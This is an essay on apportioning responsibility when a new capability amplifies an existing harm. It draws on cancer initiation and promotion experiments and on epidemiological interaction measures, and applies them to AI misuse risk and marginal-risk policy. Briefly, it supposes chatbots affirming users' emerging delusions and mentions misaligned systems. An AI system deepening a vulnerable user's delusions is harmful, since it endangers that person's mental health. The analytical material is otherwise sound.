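# Attributing harm when a new capability amplifies a risk that already exists

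## The problem and a worked example

Attributing a harm means working out what caused it and how much of it belongs to each cause. This gets hard when something new makes an existing danger worse. For example, a smoker takes a job that exposes him to asbestos and later develops lung cancer. Or a man who has wanted for years to break into his former employer's network gets software that finds a way in. Harm follows in both cases, and someone has to decide how much of it to attribute to the asbestos or the software. "None" is a tempting answer because the danger already existed, and "all" is about as tempting because the harm would not have happened without the new thing.

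Epidemiologists argued over cases like the smoker's through the 1970s, and courts have to decide them even if the theory is unsettled. The same problem now arises in arguments about artificial intelligence. Many of the dangers people fear from AI systems existed before those systems did (engineered pathogens, attacks on computer networks, and delusions, which can deepen over weeks of talking with a chatbot).

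### The basic terms

Cancer research has the clearest words for the two parts, initiation and promotion, a distinction that dates back to experiments on mouse skin. The US National Cancer Institute's entry *tumor initiation* describes a process that changes normal cells so that they can form tumors. The institute's entry *tumor promotion* describes a process that stimulates existing tumors to grow, but promoters cannot cause tumors to form.

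When these terms are applied to harm in general, an *initiator* is the factor that creates the hazard, such as a mutation, an intention to attack or a person's vulnerability. A *promoter* does little or nothing alone but increases the harm once an initiator is present. *Enabler* is a looser term for any person, product or capability that makes it easier for a harm to happen, whether it acts as a promoter, an initiator or both.

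A *but-for cause* is a factor without which the particular harm would not have happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. Applying it requires imagining what would have happened without the factor, and there is usually more than one possibility. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ann, who took two aspirins for a headache. Otherwise, she might have taken none, or three, or two paracetamol tablets, or gone to bed with a wet towel round her head. The question "Did the aspirin cure her?" has no definite answer until someone specifies which of these alternatives to compare with what she did. The alternative chosen, in which the factor in question is absent, is the *baseline*.

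### Four invented numbers

The example below is invented, and later sections reuse it. It gives the risk of an injury per 100,000 people, depending on which of two factors they have.

| | Without the promoter | With the promoter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the initiator | 2 | 2 |
| With the initiator | 20 | 100 |

Two people in 100,000 suffer the injury for reasons that involve neither factor. The initiator alone raises the figure to 20, so it adds 18. The promoter alone adds nothing. People with both factors have a risk of 100 per 100,000, which is 80 more than the 2 + 18 + 0 = 20 we would expect if the separate effects just added together. This extra 80 is the *joint excess*, the risk beyond that sum that appears only when both factors are present.

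VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, write the same quantity as the risk with both factors, minus the risk with each alone, plus the risk with neither. Here that is 100 − 20 − 2 + 2 = 80. Each single-factor figure includes the 2 background cases, so subtracting both figures removes the background twice, and adding 2 restores it once.

Suppose a health authority could remove one factor from 100,000 people who have both. Removing the promoter would cut cases from 100 to 20, preventing 80, while removing the initiator would cut them from 100 to 2, preventing 98. These figures add up to 178, although only 98 cases are above the background. Both figures are correct, but the sum counts the 80 joint cases twice, because each needed both factors and removing either one would prevent it.

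The same thing happens in a hypothetical lung cancer table from Pearce and Greenland (2022), *On the Evolution of Concepts of Causal and Preventive Interdependence*. The risks per 1,000 people are 1 with neither exposure, 5 with asbestos, 10 with smoking and 35 with both. Among 1,000 people with both exposures, removing smoking prevents 30 cases and removing asbestos prevents 25, which add up to 55 even though there are only 35 cases. Dawid and colleagues conclude from this sort of result that one may call smoking *a* cause of a man's cancer, but that calling it *the* cause suggests the candidate causes exclude one another, which they don't.

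The four risks generally give limited information about individuals. Pearce and Greenland imagine a group of two people. One falls ill if he meets either exposure, the other only if she meets both. The average risk is then 0 with neither exposure, 50% with either alone and 100% with both, so the joint excess is zero, even though the second person's illness required both exposures. The averages would be the same in a group where one person reacts only to the first exposure and the other only to the second.

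The invented example is simpler than most real pairs of causes. It avoids this problem because its promoter has no effect on its own. If we also assume that neither factor ever protects anyone, the 100 cases can split in only one way: 2 people who would have been injured anyway, 18 who needed only the initiator, and 80 who needed both.

VanderWeele and Knol use data on smoking and asbestos that Hilt and colleagues reported in 1986. Scaled to 100,000 people, the lung cancer risk was 110 with neither exposure, 670 with asbestos alone, 950 with smoking alone and 4,500 with both. The joint excess, meaning the risk beyond what the two exposures would produce if their separate effects simply added, is 2,990, which is most of the risk in the group with both. But asbestos alone raises the risk about sixfold, so it is not a pure promoter. Pooled evidence also suggests a weaker combined effect than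 these data do. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, compared the extra risk from both exposures together with the sum of the extra risks from each alone. The ratio was 1.44 in studies that start from patients and look back, and 1.11 in studies that follow people forward, where the confidence interval reached down to 1.00, meaning no joint excess. The invented example is deliberately stark, with a corresponding ratio of 98 to 18, or about 5.4.

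The Hilt data also show how ratios can mislead. Asbestos multiplied the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and by only 4.7 for smokers, so it looks like a smaller problem for smokers. But it added 560 cases per 100,000 non-smokers and 3,550 per 100,000 smokers. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if there were only enough money to clear asbestos from some homes, starting with smokers' homes would save more lives, whereas the ratios would suggest starting with non-smokers' homes. This is why the joint excess is calculated from differences in risk.

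### What plays the initiator when the new factor is an AI system

Three kinds of initiator matter for AI. The most discussed is a person's intention. Someone who wants to release a pathogen or extort money from a hospital has that aim with or without an AI system, but the system may supply knowledge or labour that the person lacks. In the table, the initiator-alone figure is the harm that would-be attackers cause without AI. The promoter-alone figure is the harm of this kind caused by people who use AI but don't want to attack anyone, and it should be near zero.

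A person's vulnerability can play the same part. Some people have a predisposition to psychosis, a condition in which a person loses touch with reality, and long conversations with a chatbot that affirms an emerging delusion might trigger an episode or make one worse. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Assuming that the promoter-alone figure is at the background level is also much less safe here, because it would mean that chatbots never bring on psychosis in people without the predisposition.

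The remaining kind is a flaw in a computer system that lets an intruder in. Such a flaw may go unnoticed for years, and an AI system that searches code quickly can find it sooner. An attack through it usually has two initiators, the flaw and someone's intention to exploit it. A table with two factors has room for only one of these, so an analyst has to hold the other fixed and say so.

All of this assumes that the AI system is the promoter, which is contested. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, records eight speakers who reason that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, so any danger to civilisation starts with human misuse. Other classifications allow that the AI system may be the starter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates misuse, where people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm, from malfunctions, where the systems fail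 or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and it says a risk may fall under both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes in its list of risks mass harm from AI capabilities through malicious people, misaligned systems (ones that pursue goals their makers did not intend) or failure.

The role of an AI system therefore needs testing in each case, and the figure to check is the promoter-alone rate. Suppose that rate were 12 in the invented example instead of 2. The supposed promoter would then cause 10 cases per 100,000 in people who had no initiator, and the joint excess would fall to 100 − 20 − 12 + 2 = 70. The factor would be both an initiator and a promoter, and its maker could not defend itself for those 10 cases by saying that the danger already existed.

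### Three questions that people run together

"How much of this harm is due to the new factor?" can mean at least three things: whether the factor contributed to what happened to a particular person, how many more people are harmed because the factor exists, or who should answer for the harm, whether by paying, changing a product or going to prison. An argument that switches between these questions is usually a bad one, because their answers can be very different.

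In the invented example, the promoter adds 80 cases per 100,000 people who have the initiator and none among the rest, so its total effect in a population depends on how common the initiator is. If one person in a hundred has the initiator, giving the promoter to 100,000 people exposes 1,000 who can be harmed by it and adds 0.8 of a case. The overall risk rises from 2.18 to 2.98 per 100,000, an increase that a national statistician might well miss.

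Although the promoter barely shows in the national figures, it is very probably a cause of the injury in someone who had both factors and has already been injured. Statisticians call the chance that it was a but-for cause of that person's injury the *probability of causation*. Dawid and colleagues show that, if people with and without the factor are otherwise comparable, this probability is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the risk with the factor divided by the risk without it. The promoter raises the risk from 20 to 100 among people with the initiator, so RR is 5 and the probability is at least 80%. It is exactly 80% if the promoter never protects anyone, and without that assumption it could be anything from 80% to 100%.

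The gap can also run in the other direction. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that job training raised incomes across a population, but that most trainees who ended up with high incomes would have had them anyway.

Neither number determines who should be held responsible. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an English case that illustrates this, *Sienkiewicz v. Greif*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2011. A person had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after being exposed to asbestos both at work and in the general environment. The workplace exposure had multiplied the risk by only about 1.18. By the formula above, that guarantees only about a 15% probability of causation, far below "more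 likely than not". The court nonetheless placed full responsibility on the workplace exposure because it had "materially increased the risk". People can disagree about the ruling while accepting all the figures, because it depends on what employers owe their workers as well as on the effects of asbestos.

There are four competing views on who should answer for a harm. On the added-harm view, an enabler answers only for its *marginal risk*, the difference it makes to the baseline of what would have happened anyway. On the full joint causation view, anyone who supplies a factor that a harm needed is a cause of the whole harm, however many other people supplied something equally necessary. Supporters of divided shares split responsibility into portions that add up to 100%. Luo, Deng and colleagues, for instance, split a case equally between two factors that both played an active part in it.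 On the last view, responsibility stays with the starter, typically the person who freely and deliberately set out to do harm, and the enabler's contribution is part of the background against which that person acted.

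## Initiation and promotion in cancer research

Applying most of these views requires knowing which factor started the harm and which amplified it. Cancer researchers took up this problem in the 1940s. Unlike courts and regulators, they could give mice one factor alone, or both in either order, and choose how long to wait in between.

### The mouse-skin experiments

In 1944 J. C. Mottram painted mouse skin once with benzpyrene, a carcinogen found in soot and coal tar, and then repeatedly with croton oil, which irritates the skin. The mice grew tumours. Mottram also claimed that croton oil had a stronger effect when applied before the carcinogen as well as after it. Because of the war he had too few animals to be sure, so Berenblum and Shubik repeated and extended his work in *The Role of Croton Oil Applications, Associated with a Single Painting* (1947).

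Their main experiment used DMBA, a more potent carcinogen. Of the 37 mice that received one dose of DMBA and then croton oil twice a week for 20 weeks, 20 developed tumours, which were benign warts. DMBA alone produced a tumour in 1 of 38 mice, and croton oil alone produced none in 41. Giving croton oil for two weeks before the DMBA as well as afterwards made no significant difference (24 of 42 mice developed tumours), so Berenblum and Shubik rejected that part of Mottram's account.

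These results look much like the invented example with four numbers. If we assume that mice given neither treatment get no tumours, the joint excess is 54 − 3 − 0 + 0, or about 51 percentage points, which means that almost all the tumours needed both treatments.

Another possible explanation is that croton oil is just a very weak carcinogen, so that two doses, each too small to matter alone, add up to enough. If so, the order shouldn't matter. Berenblum and Haran (1955), in *The Significance of the Sequence of Initiating and Promoting Actions*, tested this by giving two groups of mice the same treatments in opposite orders, three weeks apart. When DMBA came first, 11 of 22 mice developed tumours. When the 40 applications of croton oil came first, 2 of 20 did, with one tumour each. One of those tumours appeared before the mouse had received any DMBA and the other only two weeks after the DMBA,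 so they attributed both to a weak carcinogenic effect of the croton oil itself.

Berenblum and Shubik also tested how long the effect of the first dose lasts. In *A New, Quantitative, Approach to the Study of the Stages* (1947), they waited between 3 days and 20 weeks before starting the croton oil. The share of mice with tumours was 58% after the shortest wait and 57.5% after the longest, though the tumours appeared later by roughly the length of the wait. *The Persistence of Latent Tumour Cells Induced in the Mouse's Skin* (1949) extended the wait to 43 weeks, a large part of a mouse's life. Tumours appeared in 9 of 22 mice, compared with 53 of 100 after a wait of three weeks. The number of mice with tumours in the four control groups of 25 ranged from 7 to 17, so the lower rate after 43 weeks could easily be chance.

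| Treatment | Mice with tumours | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Initiator alone | 1 of 38 | One dose of DMBA explains the tumours without croton oil |
| Promoter alone | 0 of 41 | Croton oil explains the tumours without DMBA |
| Initiator, then promoter | 20 of 37 | A single dose of carcinogen has no effect that croton oil can bring out |
| Promoter, then initiator | 2 of 20 (11 of 22 in the usual order) | The two treatments simply add up |
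| Initiator, 43-week wait, promoter | 9 of 22 (53 of 100 after 3 weeks) | The first dose wears off within a few months |
| Neither | No such group | Nothing |

The lack of an untreated group matters less than it might seem. Balmain (2022) notes in *Peto's paradox revisited* that, in historical data, skin tumours are normally very rare in untreated mice. The mice that received only croton oil had no tumours, which suggests a background rate near zero unless croton oil prevents tumours.

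Berenblum and Shubik's results also suggested that the initiator determines how many tumours there will be and the promoter determines when they appear. When they tried three carcinogens as the first dose and kept the croton oil the same, the share of mice with tumours varied from about 30% to 58%, but the average time until a tumour appeared stayed at around ten weeks. Dibenzanthracene, one of the three carcinogens, had long been a puzzle because it caused tumours at a very small dose compared with other carcinogens, but the tumours took a long time to appear. Berenblum and Shubik explained this by concluding that it was a strong initiator and a weak promoter.

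### Whether initiated cells really persist

The claim that initiation is permanent was more disputed than the table suggests. Several later groups found that delaying promotion reduced the number of tumours. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981) found the same in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, although Shubik was one of the two researchers who originally made the claim.

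But a long wait also makes the mice older, and old skin might respond less. To separate the effect of ageing from the loss of initiated cells, Stenbäck and colleagues gave some mice their first dose of DMBA at 68 weeks of age and started the promoter straight away. These mice had only about half as many tumours as mice that received both treatments young, even though their initiated cells had no time to disappear. Stenbäck and colleagues concluded that ageing explained most or all of the drop in tumours after a long wait.

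Stenbäck and colleagues also had doubts about the 1949 experiment itself. They estimated that each mouse had received about 300 micrograms of DMBA on a small patch of skin. That much usually causes severe ulcers, some deaths and several tumours per mouse, but Berenblum and Shubik had reported few deaths and no tumours in about half the animals. Stenbäck and colleagues could not rule out a technical error. They also suggested that skin parasites, common in laboratory mice at the time, might have thickened the skin and protected it.

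Better evidence for persistence has come from sequencing DNA. Allan Balmain's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, repeated the experiment but waited 6 to 12 months after DMBA before applying the promoter TPA, the active ingredient of croton oil. Tumours still formed, and the researchers sequenced the whole genomes of the malignant ones. Balmain reports that these had the same cancer-driving mutations as tumours from mice given the promoter after two weeks. They also had DMBA's mutational signature, the pattern of DNA changes characteristic of that carcinogen, and some had 40,000 to 50,000 mutations of that pattern. So the tumours grew from cells that DMBA had damaged months earlier, which the tumour counts of the 1940s could not have shown.

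The published account, *Long-Term Latency of Highly Mutated Cells in Normal Mouse Skin Is Reversed* (2025), adds that neither the immune system nor competition from healthy cells removed the mutated ones. Tissue damage triggered promotion, but ordinary cell turnover did not. Wounding, TPA and obesity all increased promotion without adding mutations. According to The Cancer Researcher, a magazine that summarised the work, the team also treated pregnant mice with DMBA to initiate cells in the embryo. The offspring developed no tumours unless they received TPA as adults.

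### The two-stage clonal expansion model

The mouse results suggest a simple mathematical model, which has two stages separated by a period of growth. Its approximate form takes four steps:

1. Normal cells in a tissue become initiated at a rate of ν cells a year.
2. Initiated cells divide and die. If they divide faster than they die, their number grows at a net rate g, so a cell initiated at age s has on average e^(g(t − s)) descendants by age t.
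3. Adding up the descendants of all the cells initiated between birth and age t gives an expected total of (ν/g) × (e^(gt) − 1).
4. Each initiated cell becomes malignant at a rate of μ a year.

Multiplying the last two gives the hazard, which is the rate at which cancers appear at age t among people who don't yet have one:

hazard at age t ≈ (νμ/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The approximation works while the cancer is rare, and it ignores the time between the first malignant cell and a diagnosis. An initiator raises ν, and a promoter raises g, which is in the exponent. If g is 0.10 a year without a promoter, the part of the formula that depends on g is (e^4 − 1)/0.10, or about 536, at age 40. If a promoter raises g to 0.15, that part becomes (e^6 − 1)/0.15, or about 2,683. The promoter therefore multiplies the hazard at that age by about five, whereas doubling the rate of initiation only doubles it.

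The comparison depends on how long the exposure lasts. The figures below are multiples of the hazard for a person of the same age with neither change.

| | After 20 years | After 40 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation doubled | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Growth rate raised from 0.10 to 0.15 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 13.4 |
| Both | 4.0 | 10.0 | 26.8 |

After 20 years the two changes look equally harmful, so anyone who stopped the study then would badly underrate the promoter. At 40 years the joint excess is 10 − 2 − 5 + 1 = 4 times the ordinary hazard.

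The promoter has an effect on its own in this table because the ordinary hazard already includes some initiation, from ageing for example. This may seem to contradict the definition of a promoter, but if nobody has any initiated cells (ν = 0), the hazard is zero however large g is. A promoter alone therefore looks harmless only in a population without hidden initiators.

The model also predicts the effect of stopping an exposure. If someone's growth rate is 0.15 for the first 20 years and 0.10 for the next 20, their hazard at age 40 is 1.9 times the ordinary level, compared with 5 times if the promoter had continued. If someone's rate of initiation is instead double for the first 20 years and normal afterwards, their hazard at 40 is also 1.9 times the ordinary level, compared with 2 times if the exposure had continued. Removing the promoter halfway through therefore avoids most of the extra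 hazard, while removing the initiator then avoids very little, because the cells initiated early have had the longest time to multiply.

It is less certain whether human cancers follow this model. In 1954 Armitage and Doll found that cancer rates rise with roughly the sixth power of age, and many researchers took this to mean that a cell needs about six separate mutations to become cancerous. Balmain points out that two-stage models with growth between the stages can also fit the human data. Cancer rates by age can't show which model is right, which is why the experiments matter.

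### Air pollution and lung cancer

The most detailed modern test of the two-stage idea concerns lung cancer in people who have never smoked. Many of these tumours have a mutation in EGFR, a gene that helps control cell growth, but researchers have struggled to find a mutational signature pointing to an outside cause. *Lung adenocarcinoma promotion by air pollutants* (Hill, Lim and colleagues, 2023) proposes that fine particles in polluted air promote the growth of cells that already have these mutations, rather than causing the mutations.

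Hill and colleagues' epidemiological evidence covers 32,957 cases of lung cancer with EGFR mutations in four countries. In England, South Korea and Taiwan, they compared areas with different average levels of particles up to 2.5 micrometres across. For each extra microgram of these particles per cubic metre, the estimated number of cases per 100,000 people was higher by 0.63 in England, 0.71 in South Korea and 1.82 in Taiwan. They acknowledge that averages for whole areas can't show that the people who breathed the most particles were the ones who fell ill.

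Hill and colleagues had better exposure records in Canada, where they could trace the addresses of 228 women with lung cancer who had never smoked. Among those with high exposure over three years, 73% of the cancers had an EGFR mutation, compared with 40% among those with low exposure. Over 20 years the gap was smaller (50% and 38%) and could have been due to chance. They suggest that three years of pollution may be enough for these cancers to develop. That would fit a promoter acting on cells that are already mutated, but the group is small and includes only people who already had cancer. Among 407,509 participants in the UK Biobank health study, each extra microgram was associated with an 8% higher rate of lung cancer of any type.

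The mouse experiments are stronger evidence about cause. Hill and colleagues switched on a human EGFR mutation in a few lung cells in mice, then gave the mice fine particles or a salt solution for three weeks. They examined the lungs ten weeks after switching on the mutation. The mice that received particles had more early growths, and a higher dose produced a larger increase. Particles had a similar effect in mice with a mutation in KRAS, another gene that often drives lung cancer. When the researchers sequenced the tumours, they found no more mutations in the mice exposed to particles than in the others.

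The researchers also worked out much of the mechanism. Particles draw immune cells called macrophages into the lung, where they release interleukin-1β, a protein that drives inflammation. The inflammation pushes mutated cells in the air sacs into a state like that of cells repairing an injury, in which they can grow more easily. The particles had no detectable effect in mice that lacked much of their immune system. Fewer cancers formed when mice received an antibody that blocks interleukin-1β during the exposure. The antibody did not alter the mutation, so it worked on the promoting step.

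A trial in people gives some support for this. It tested canakinumab, an antibody against interleukin-1β, in 10,061 patients who had had heart attacks (Hill, Weeden and Swanton, 2024, *Tumor Promoters and Opportunities for Molecular Cancer Prevention*). The rate of new lung cancer was 67% lower in the highest-dose group than in the placebo group. But the trial's planners had not chosen lung cancer as an outcome in advance, and the drug increased fatal infections. Later trials in people with advanced lung cancer failed. Hill, Weeden and Swanton take this to suggest that sustaining an established tumour is a different process from promoting one, so blocking a promoter may help only if done early.

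How much this matters for people depends on how many healthy lungs contain mutated cells. Hill and colleagues found EGFR driver mutations (mutations that can push a cell towards cancer) in 54 of 295 samples of cancer-free lung tissue, or 18%. They also tested a subset of 81 samples for KRAS driver mutations and found them in 43, or 53%. Most of the samples came from people who had cancer in another part of the lung or elsewhere, so the figures may not hold for the general population. Even so, 3 of 19 people who had died of other cancers and had never had lung cancer had EGFR mutations in their lungs. The mutated cells themselves are scarce, and the researchers estimated that about one lung cell in 554,500 has an EGFR driver mutation.

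The mouse comparison could be roughly repeated in humans using the same tissue, because some samples contained black pigment, a sign of past exposure to polluted air. EGFR mutations were not detectably more common in those samples, but where a mutation was present, a larger share of the DNA carried it. We would expect this if pollution enlarges groups of mutated cells without creating them. However, the comparison was small, so the lack of a detectable difference in how common the mutations were is weak evidence that there is none.

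Two of the mouse results complicate the older picture. First, particles also increased early growths when the mice received them *before* the researchers switched on the mutation, whereas croton oil given before DMBA did almost nothing in the 1955 experiment. Second, the mutated cells multiplied faster only after the three weeks of exposure. Both results make sense if the inflammation outlasts the particles, and the researchers did find extra macrophages in the lungs seven weeks after the exposure ended. A newer review, *Impact of risk factors on early cancer evolution* (2025), defines promotion broadly enough to cover this, since it allows a promoting factor to act on healthy cells as well as initiated ones, and at any stage.

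Later work has made it less clear that pollution is only a promoter. For *The mutagenic forces shaping the genomes of lung cancer in never smokers*, Díaz-Gay, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sequenced lung tumours from 871 people in 28 locations who had never smoked. Tumours from more polluted places had more mutations, including types usually associated with tobacco, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Mutations caused by pollution in lung cancer in non-smokers revealed* (2025). This is an association, and other differences between the places could explain it. But particles could also damage human DNA too slowly for the 2023 study to detect, because its mice breathed them for three weeks and people breathe them for decades.

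A 2026 review, *Hallmarks of lung cancer driven by inhalable particulate matter*, describes the evidence on tobacco-type mutations differently. It lists the lack of the main tobacco signature as a typical feature of lung cancer in people exposed to particles. It also says that particles expand existing groups of mutated cells "rather than solely acting as a direct mutagen", which means they could also cause mutations directly. Experiments that changed one step at a time provide good evidence that particles promote lung cancer, but the evidence that they never initiate it is much weaker.

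### Agents that do both jobs

Pollution would not be unusual in this respect. Basu (2018), in *DNA Damage, Mutagenesis and Cancer*, explains that initiators are generally "complete carcinogens", which cause cancer without a separate promoter if the dose is large enough or repeated often enough. Ultraviolet light and tobacco smoke damage DNA and are also strong promoters. DMBA does little alone only if the dose is low enough. When Stenbäck and colleagues gave mice 100 or 300 micrograms, many developed tumours without a promoter. Those doses also injured the skin, and the healing promoted the growth of the initiated cells.

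The two roles therefore looked cleanly separate in the 1940s partly because of the doses chosen. "Initiator" and "promoter" describe what a factor does at a certain dose in a certain setting, and the same substance can change roles.

More of the known carcinogens may be promoters than researchers used to think. Balmain describes a study of mouse tumours caused by 20 known or suspected human carcinogens. Only three of the chemicals produced tumours with many mutations and a distinctive mutational signature. The tumours from the other 17 looked much like those that arise spontaneously, and Balmain suggests that these chemicals speed the growth of cells that have already mutated. The researchers had not deliberately given the mice an initiator, so in an ordinary safety test these chemicals would have appeared to cause cancer by themselves.

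The mouse-skin model is also limited because warts are not cancers. All the tumours in the early Oxford reports were benign, as *The Development of Malignant Tumours of Mouse Skin* pointed out in the 1950s. Later experiments produced malignant tumours with one dose of carcinogen followed by croton oil, but far fewer than with repeated doses of the carcinogen. The two stages explain how a growth starts and becomes visible, but it usually needs further genetic changes before it becomes dangerous.

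### Tests that carry over to other fields

Four tests from this research can help people in other fields tell whether a factor starts a harm or amplifies it. The opening example of the man with a grudge against his former employer can show how the tests work and where they fail.

The most basic test is to look at each factor alone. If people with both the software and a grudge break into networks, but people with only one of the two do not, the software looks like a promoter. This test can mislead when the initiator is hidden, because the promoter then looks like an initiator. The lung samples contained hidden mutations, and anyone who had studied particles without looking for those mutations would have concluded that particles cause cancer in people with no initiator. In the same way, a person with no visible grudge may have one that nobody noticed, and a chatbot user with no diagnosis may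 still have a predisposition to psychosis.

The order test is to check which factor came first. The man's intention came years before the software, which counts against the software having given it to him. But the factor that came first isn't necessarily the initiator, because a promoter's effects can linger, as the inflammation did in the mice that breathed particles before they had a mutation. Someone who uses a tool for months before forming a plan to attack might have got the plan from it, or might have gained skills that became useful when the plan came from elsewhere. Knowing how the tool works, as well as when the person used it, helps to distinguish these cases.

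The delay test increases the time between acquiring the grudge and acquiring the software. If the software has the same effect on a man with a ten-year-old grudge as on one with a fresh grudge, the grudge persists by itself and the software only brings it out. In Stenbäck and colleagues' experiment, old mice had fewer tumours because of their age, which became clear only from a group given both treatments late in life. Networks also change over ten years, so the man with the old grudge should be compared with someone who acquires both the grudge and the software today.

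Withdrawal means removing the suspected promoter and seeing whether the harm slows down. In the two-stage model it does, far more than when an initiator is withdrawn. Balmain notes that groups of initiated cells lose their advantage over their neighbours if promotion stops early enough. But the test can fail when the factor remains after exposure ends. According to Hill, Weeden and Swanton, the risk of disease from asbestos doesn't fall after exposure ends, possibly because the fibres stay in the body. Similarly, if the man has already copied what he needs from the software or learned how the attack works, cutting off his access may change nothing. That wouldn't show that the software was harmless or that it had started the trouble. Nor does a fall in harm after withdrawal show that a factor is only a promoter. The risk of lung cancer falls when people stop smoking, although tobacco smoke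 is both an initiator and a promoter.

The permanence of initiation in the mouse experiments may not carry over to other harms at all. A mutated cell stays mutated for most of a mouse's life, so Berenblum and Shubik could wait 43 weeks and still find it there. But grudges fade, people recover from illnesses that made them vulnerable, and companies repair the flaws in their networks, so a promoter that arrives late may have nothing to act on. Timing can then matter more than it did in the mice. Croton oil had roughly the same total effect whether it was applied early or late, but software that lets a man act on a grudge within a week may produce an attack that he would otherwise have lost interest in.

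The second is the absence of choice. The researchers decided which mice got croton oil, so mice with initiated cells were no more likely to receive it than other mice. A man with a grudge goes looking for software that will help him, so its users will include an unusual number of people who already meant to do harm. Anyone who simply compares users with everyone else will therefore blame the software for some attacks that would have happened without it. The man can also decide not to use the software once he has it, which a cell can't do.

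## The view that an enabler answers only for the harm it adds

In the invented example, the added-harm view makes whoever supplied the promoter answer for 80 of the 100 injuries among people with both factors.

The best argument for this view is that nobody should answer for harm they couldn't have prevented. If the supplier had kept the promoter off the market, 20 people would still have suffered the injury. Charging the supplier for all 100 injuries could also drive out useful products. Suppose the promoter's benefits are worth as much as avoiding 90 injuries, and the supplier earns the full value of those benefits. The promoter does more good than harm, because it adds only 80 injuries, but a supplier who has to pay for 100 will stop selling it.

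An increase in risk can also be easier to measure than the total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on context for anyone to quantify the total risk well. Researchers can't observe enough deliberate epidemics to estimate how likely the next one is, but they can give the same laboratory task to people with and without an AI system and compare the results, as uplift trials do.

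This advantage is smaller than it looks because such comparisons usually produce a ratio. A promoter that multiplies a risk by five adds 80 injuries per 100,000 if the baseline is 20, but only 0.8 if the baseline is 0.2. To calculate the marginal risk from the ratio, an analyst still needs the absolute baseline, which was the hard figure to measure.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar principle in European transport regulation. It is called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", and it requires that a new system add no risk compared with the existing state of the art. A railway that follows this rule shouldn't become more dangerous, because a new train usually replaces an old one. But a new AI model is usually used alongside existing models, so the total risk could rise even if the new model is no riskier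 than they are.

### The probability of causation

The same subtraction gives the probability of causation, or the chance that an injury would not have happened without the promoter:

probability of causation = (100 − 20) / 100 = 80%

This is the formula 1 − 1/RR from earlier, with the example's numbers filled in. The answer depends on several assumptions and can change a lot if one of them is wrong.

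People with and without the promoter have to be alike in other respects. If those who seek it out are unusually determined, and their risk without it would have been 50 rather than 20, the probability of causation is (100 − 50)/100, or only 50%.

This calculation assumes that the promoter protects no one. If it prevents 10 of the 20 injuries that the initiator would have caused alone, then only 10 of the 100 injured people would have been injured anyway. The probability that the promoter made the difference for an injured person is 90%, although the risks are still 20 without the promoter and 100 with it.

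The injured person also has to be typical of the group. Suppose half the people have a strong initiator, with a risk of 36 without the promoter, and half have a weak one, with a risk of 4. If the promoter raises everyone's risk to 100, the averages are again 20 and 100, but the probability of causation is 64% for people with the strong initiator and 96% for people with the weak one. The 80% figure is therefore correct for a person picked at random from the injured, but not once we know which initiator that person had.

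### When a factor brings harm forward

The formula counts injuries over a fixed period, regardless of when they happen. In 1988 the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected that it can therefore understate how often a factor contributed to a harm, because it counts people as unaffected if they would have suffered the harm anyway, but later.

To see how large the error can be, suppose that in a group of 100,000 people with the initiator, 100 are certain to suffer the injury eventually. Without the promoter, 2 of them are injured each year for 50 years. With the promoter, the injuries happen five times as fast, so 10 people are injured each year for 10 years.

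| Length of the study | Injuries without the promoter | Injuries with the promoter | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 | 50 | 80% |
| 10 years | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| 20 years | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| 50 years | 100 | 100 | 0% |

The promoter contributed to every one of these injuries by making it happen sooner. An injury that would have happened in year 50 happens in year 10, and one that would have happened in year 10 happens in year 2. Yet the formula never gives more than 80%, and it gives zero if the study lasts long enough.

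After ten years the figures are 20 and 100, as in the original example. So a ten-year study can't distinguish this case from one in which the promoter injures 80 people who would otherwise never have been injured and has no effect on the other 20. The formula gives what Greenland and Robins called the *excess fraction*. They called the share of cases in which the factor played a part the *etiologic fraction*. If the promoter never prevents or delays an injury, the ten-year figures show only that the etiologic fraction is between 80% and 100%. The formula's 80% is still the correct probability that an injured person would otherwise have got through the ten years unharmed.

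Promoters often work by bringing harm forward, as croton oil seemed to do in Berenblum and Shubik's mice. Similarly, software might find a flaw in March that the man with the grudge would have found himself in November. The year's count of attacks would be the same either way. But if his former employer would have repaired the flaw in June, the software has caused an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Bringing an attack forward is therefore more serious when someone is working on a defence.

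A supporter of the added-harm view can reply that we should measure the harm in time rather than in cases. In the table, the injuries happen on average after 5 years instead of 25, so the supplier would answer for 2,000 lost years of uninjured life. This keeps the principle that only the difference counts. But researchers would have to follow people for 50 years to find that total, and even then they couldn't tell how much time any particular person had lost.

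### How marginal risk entered AI policy

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, was an early statement of the idea for AI. It concerns open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the paper gives an initial framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, which is the risk they add compared with closed models and sources other than AI. For example, if a model provides instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, releasing it may add little risk, even if the instructions look alarming.

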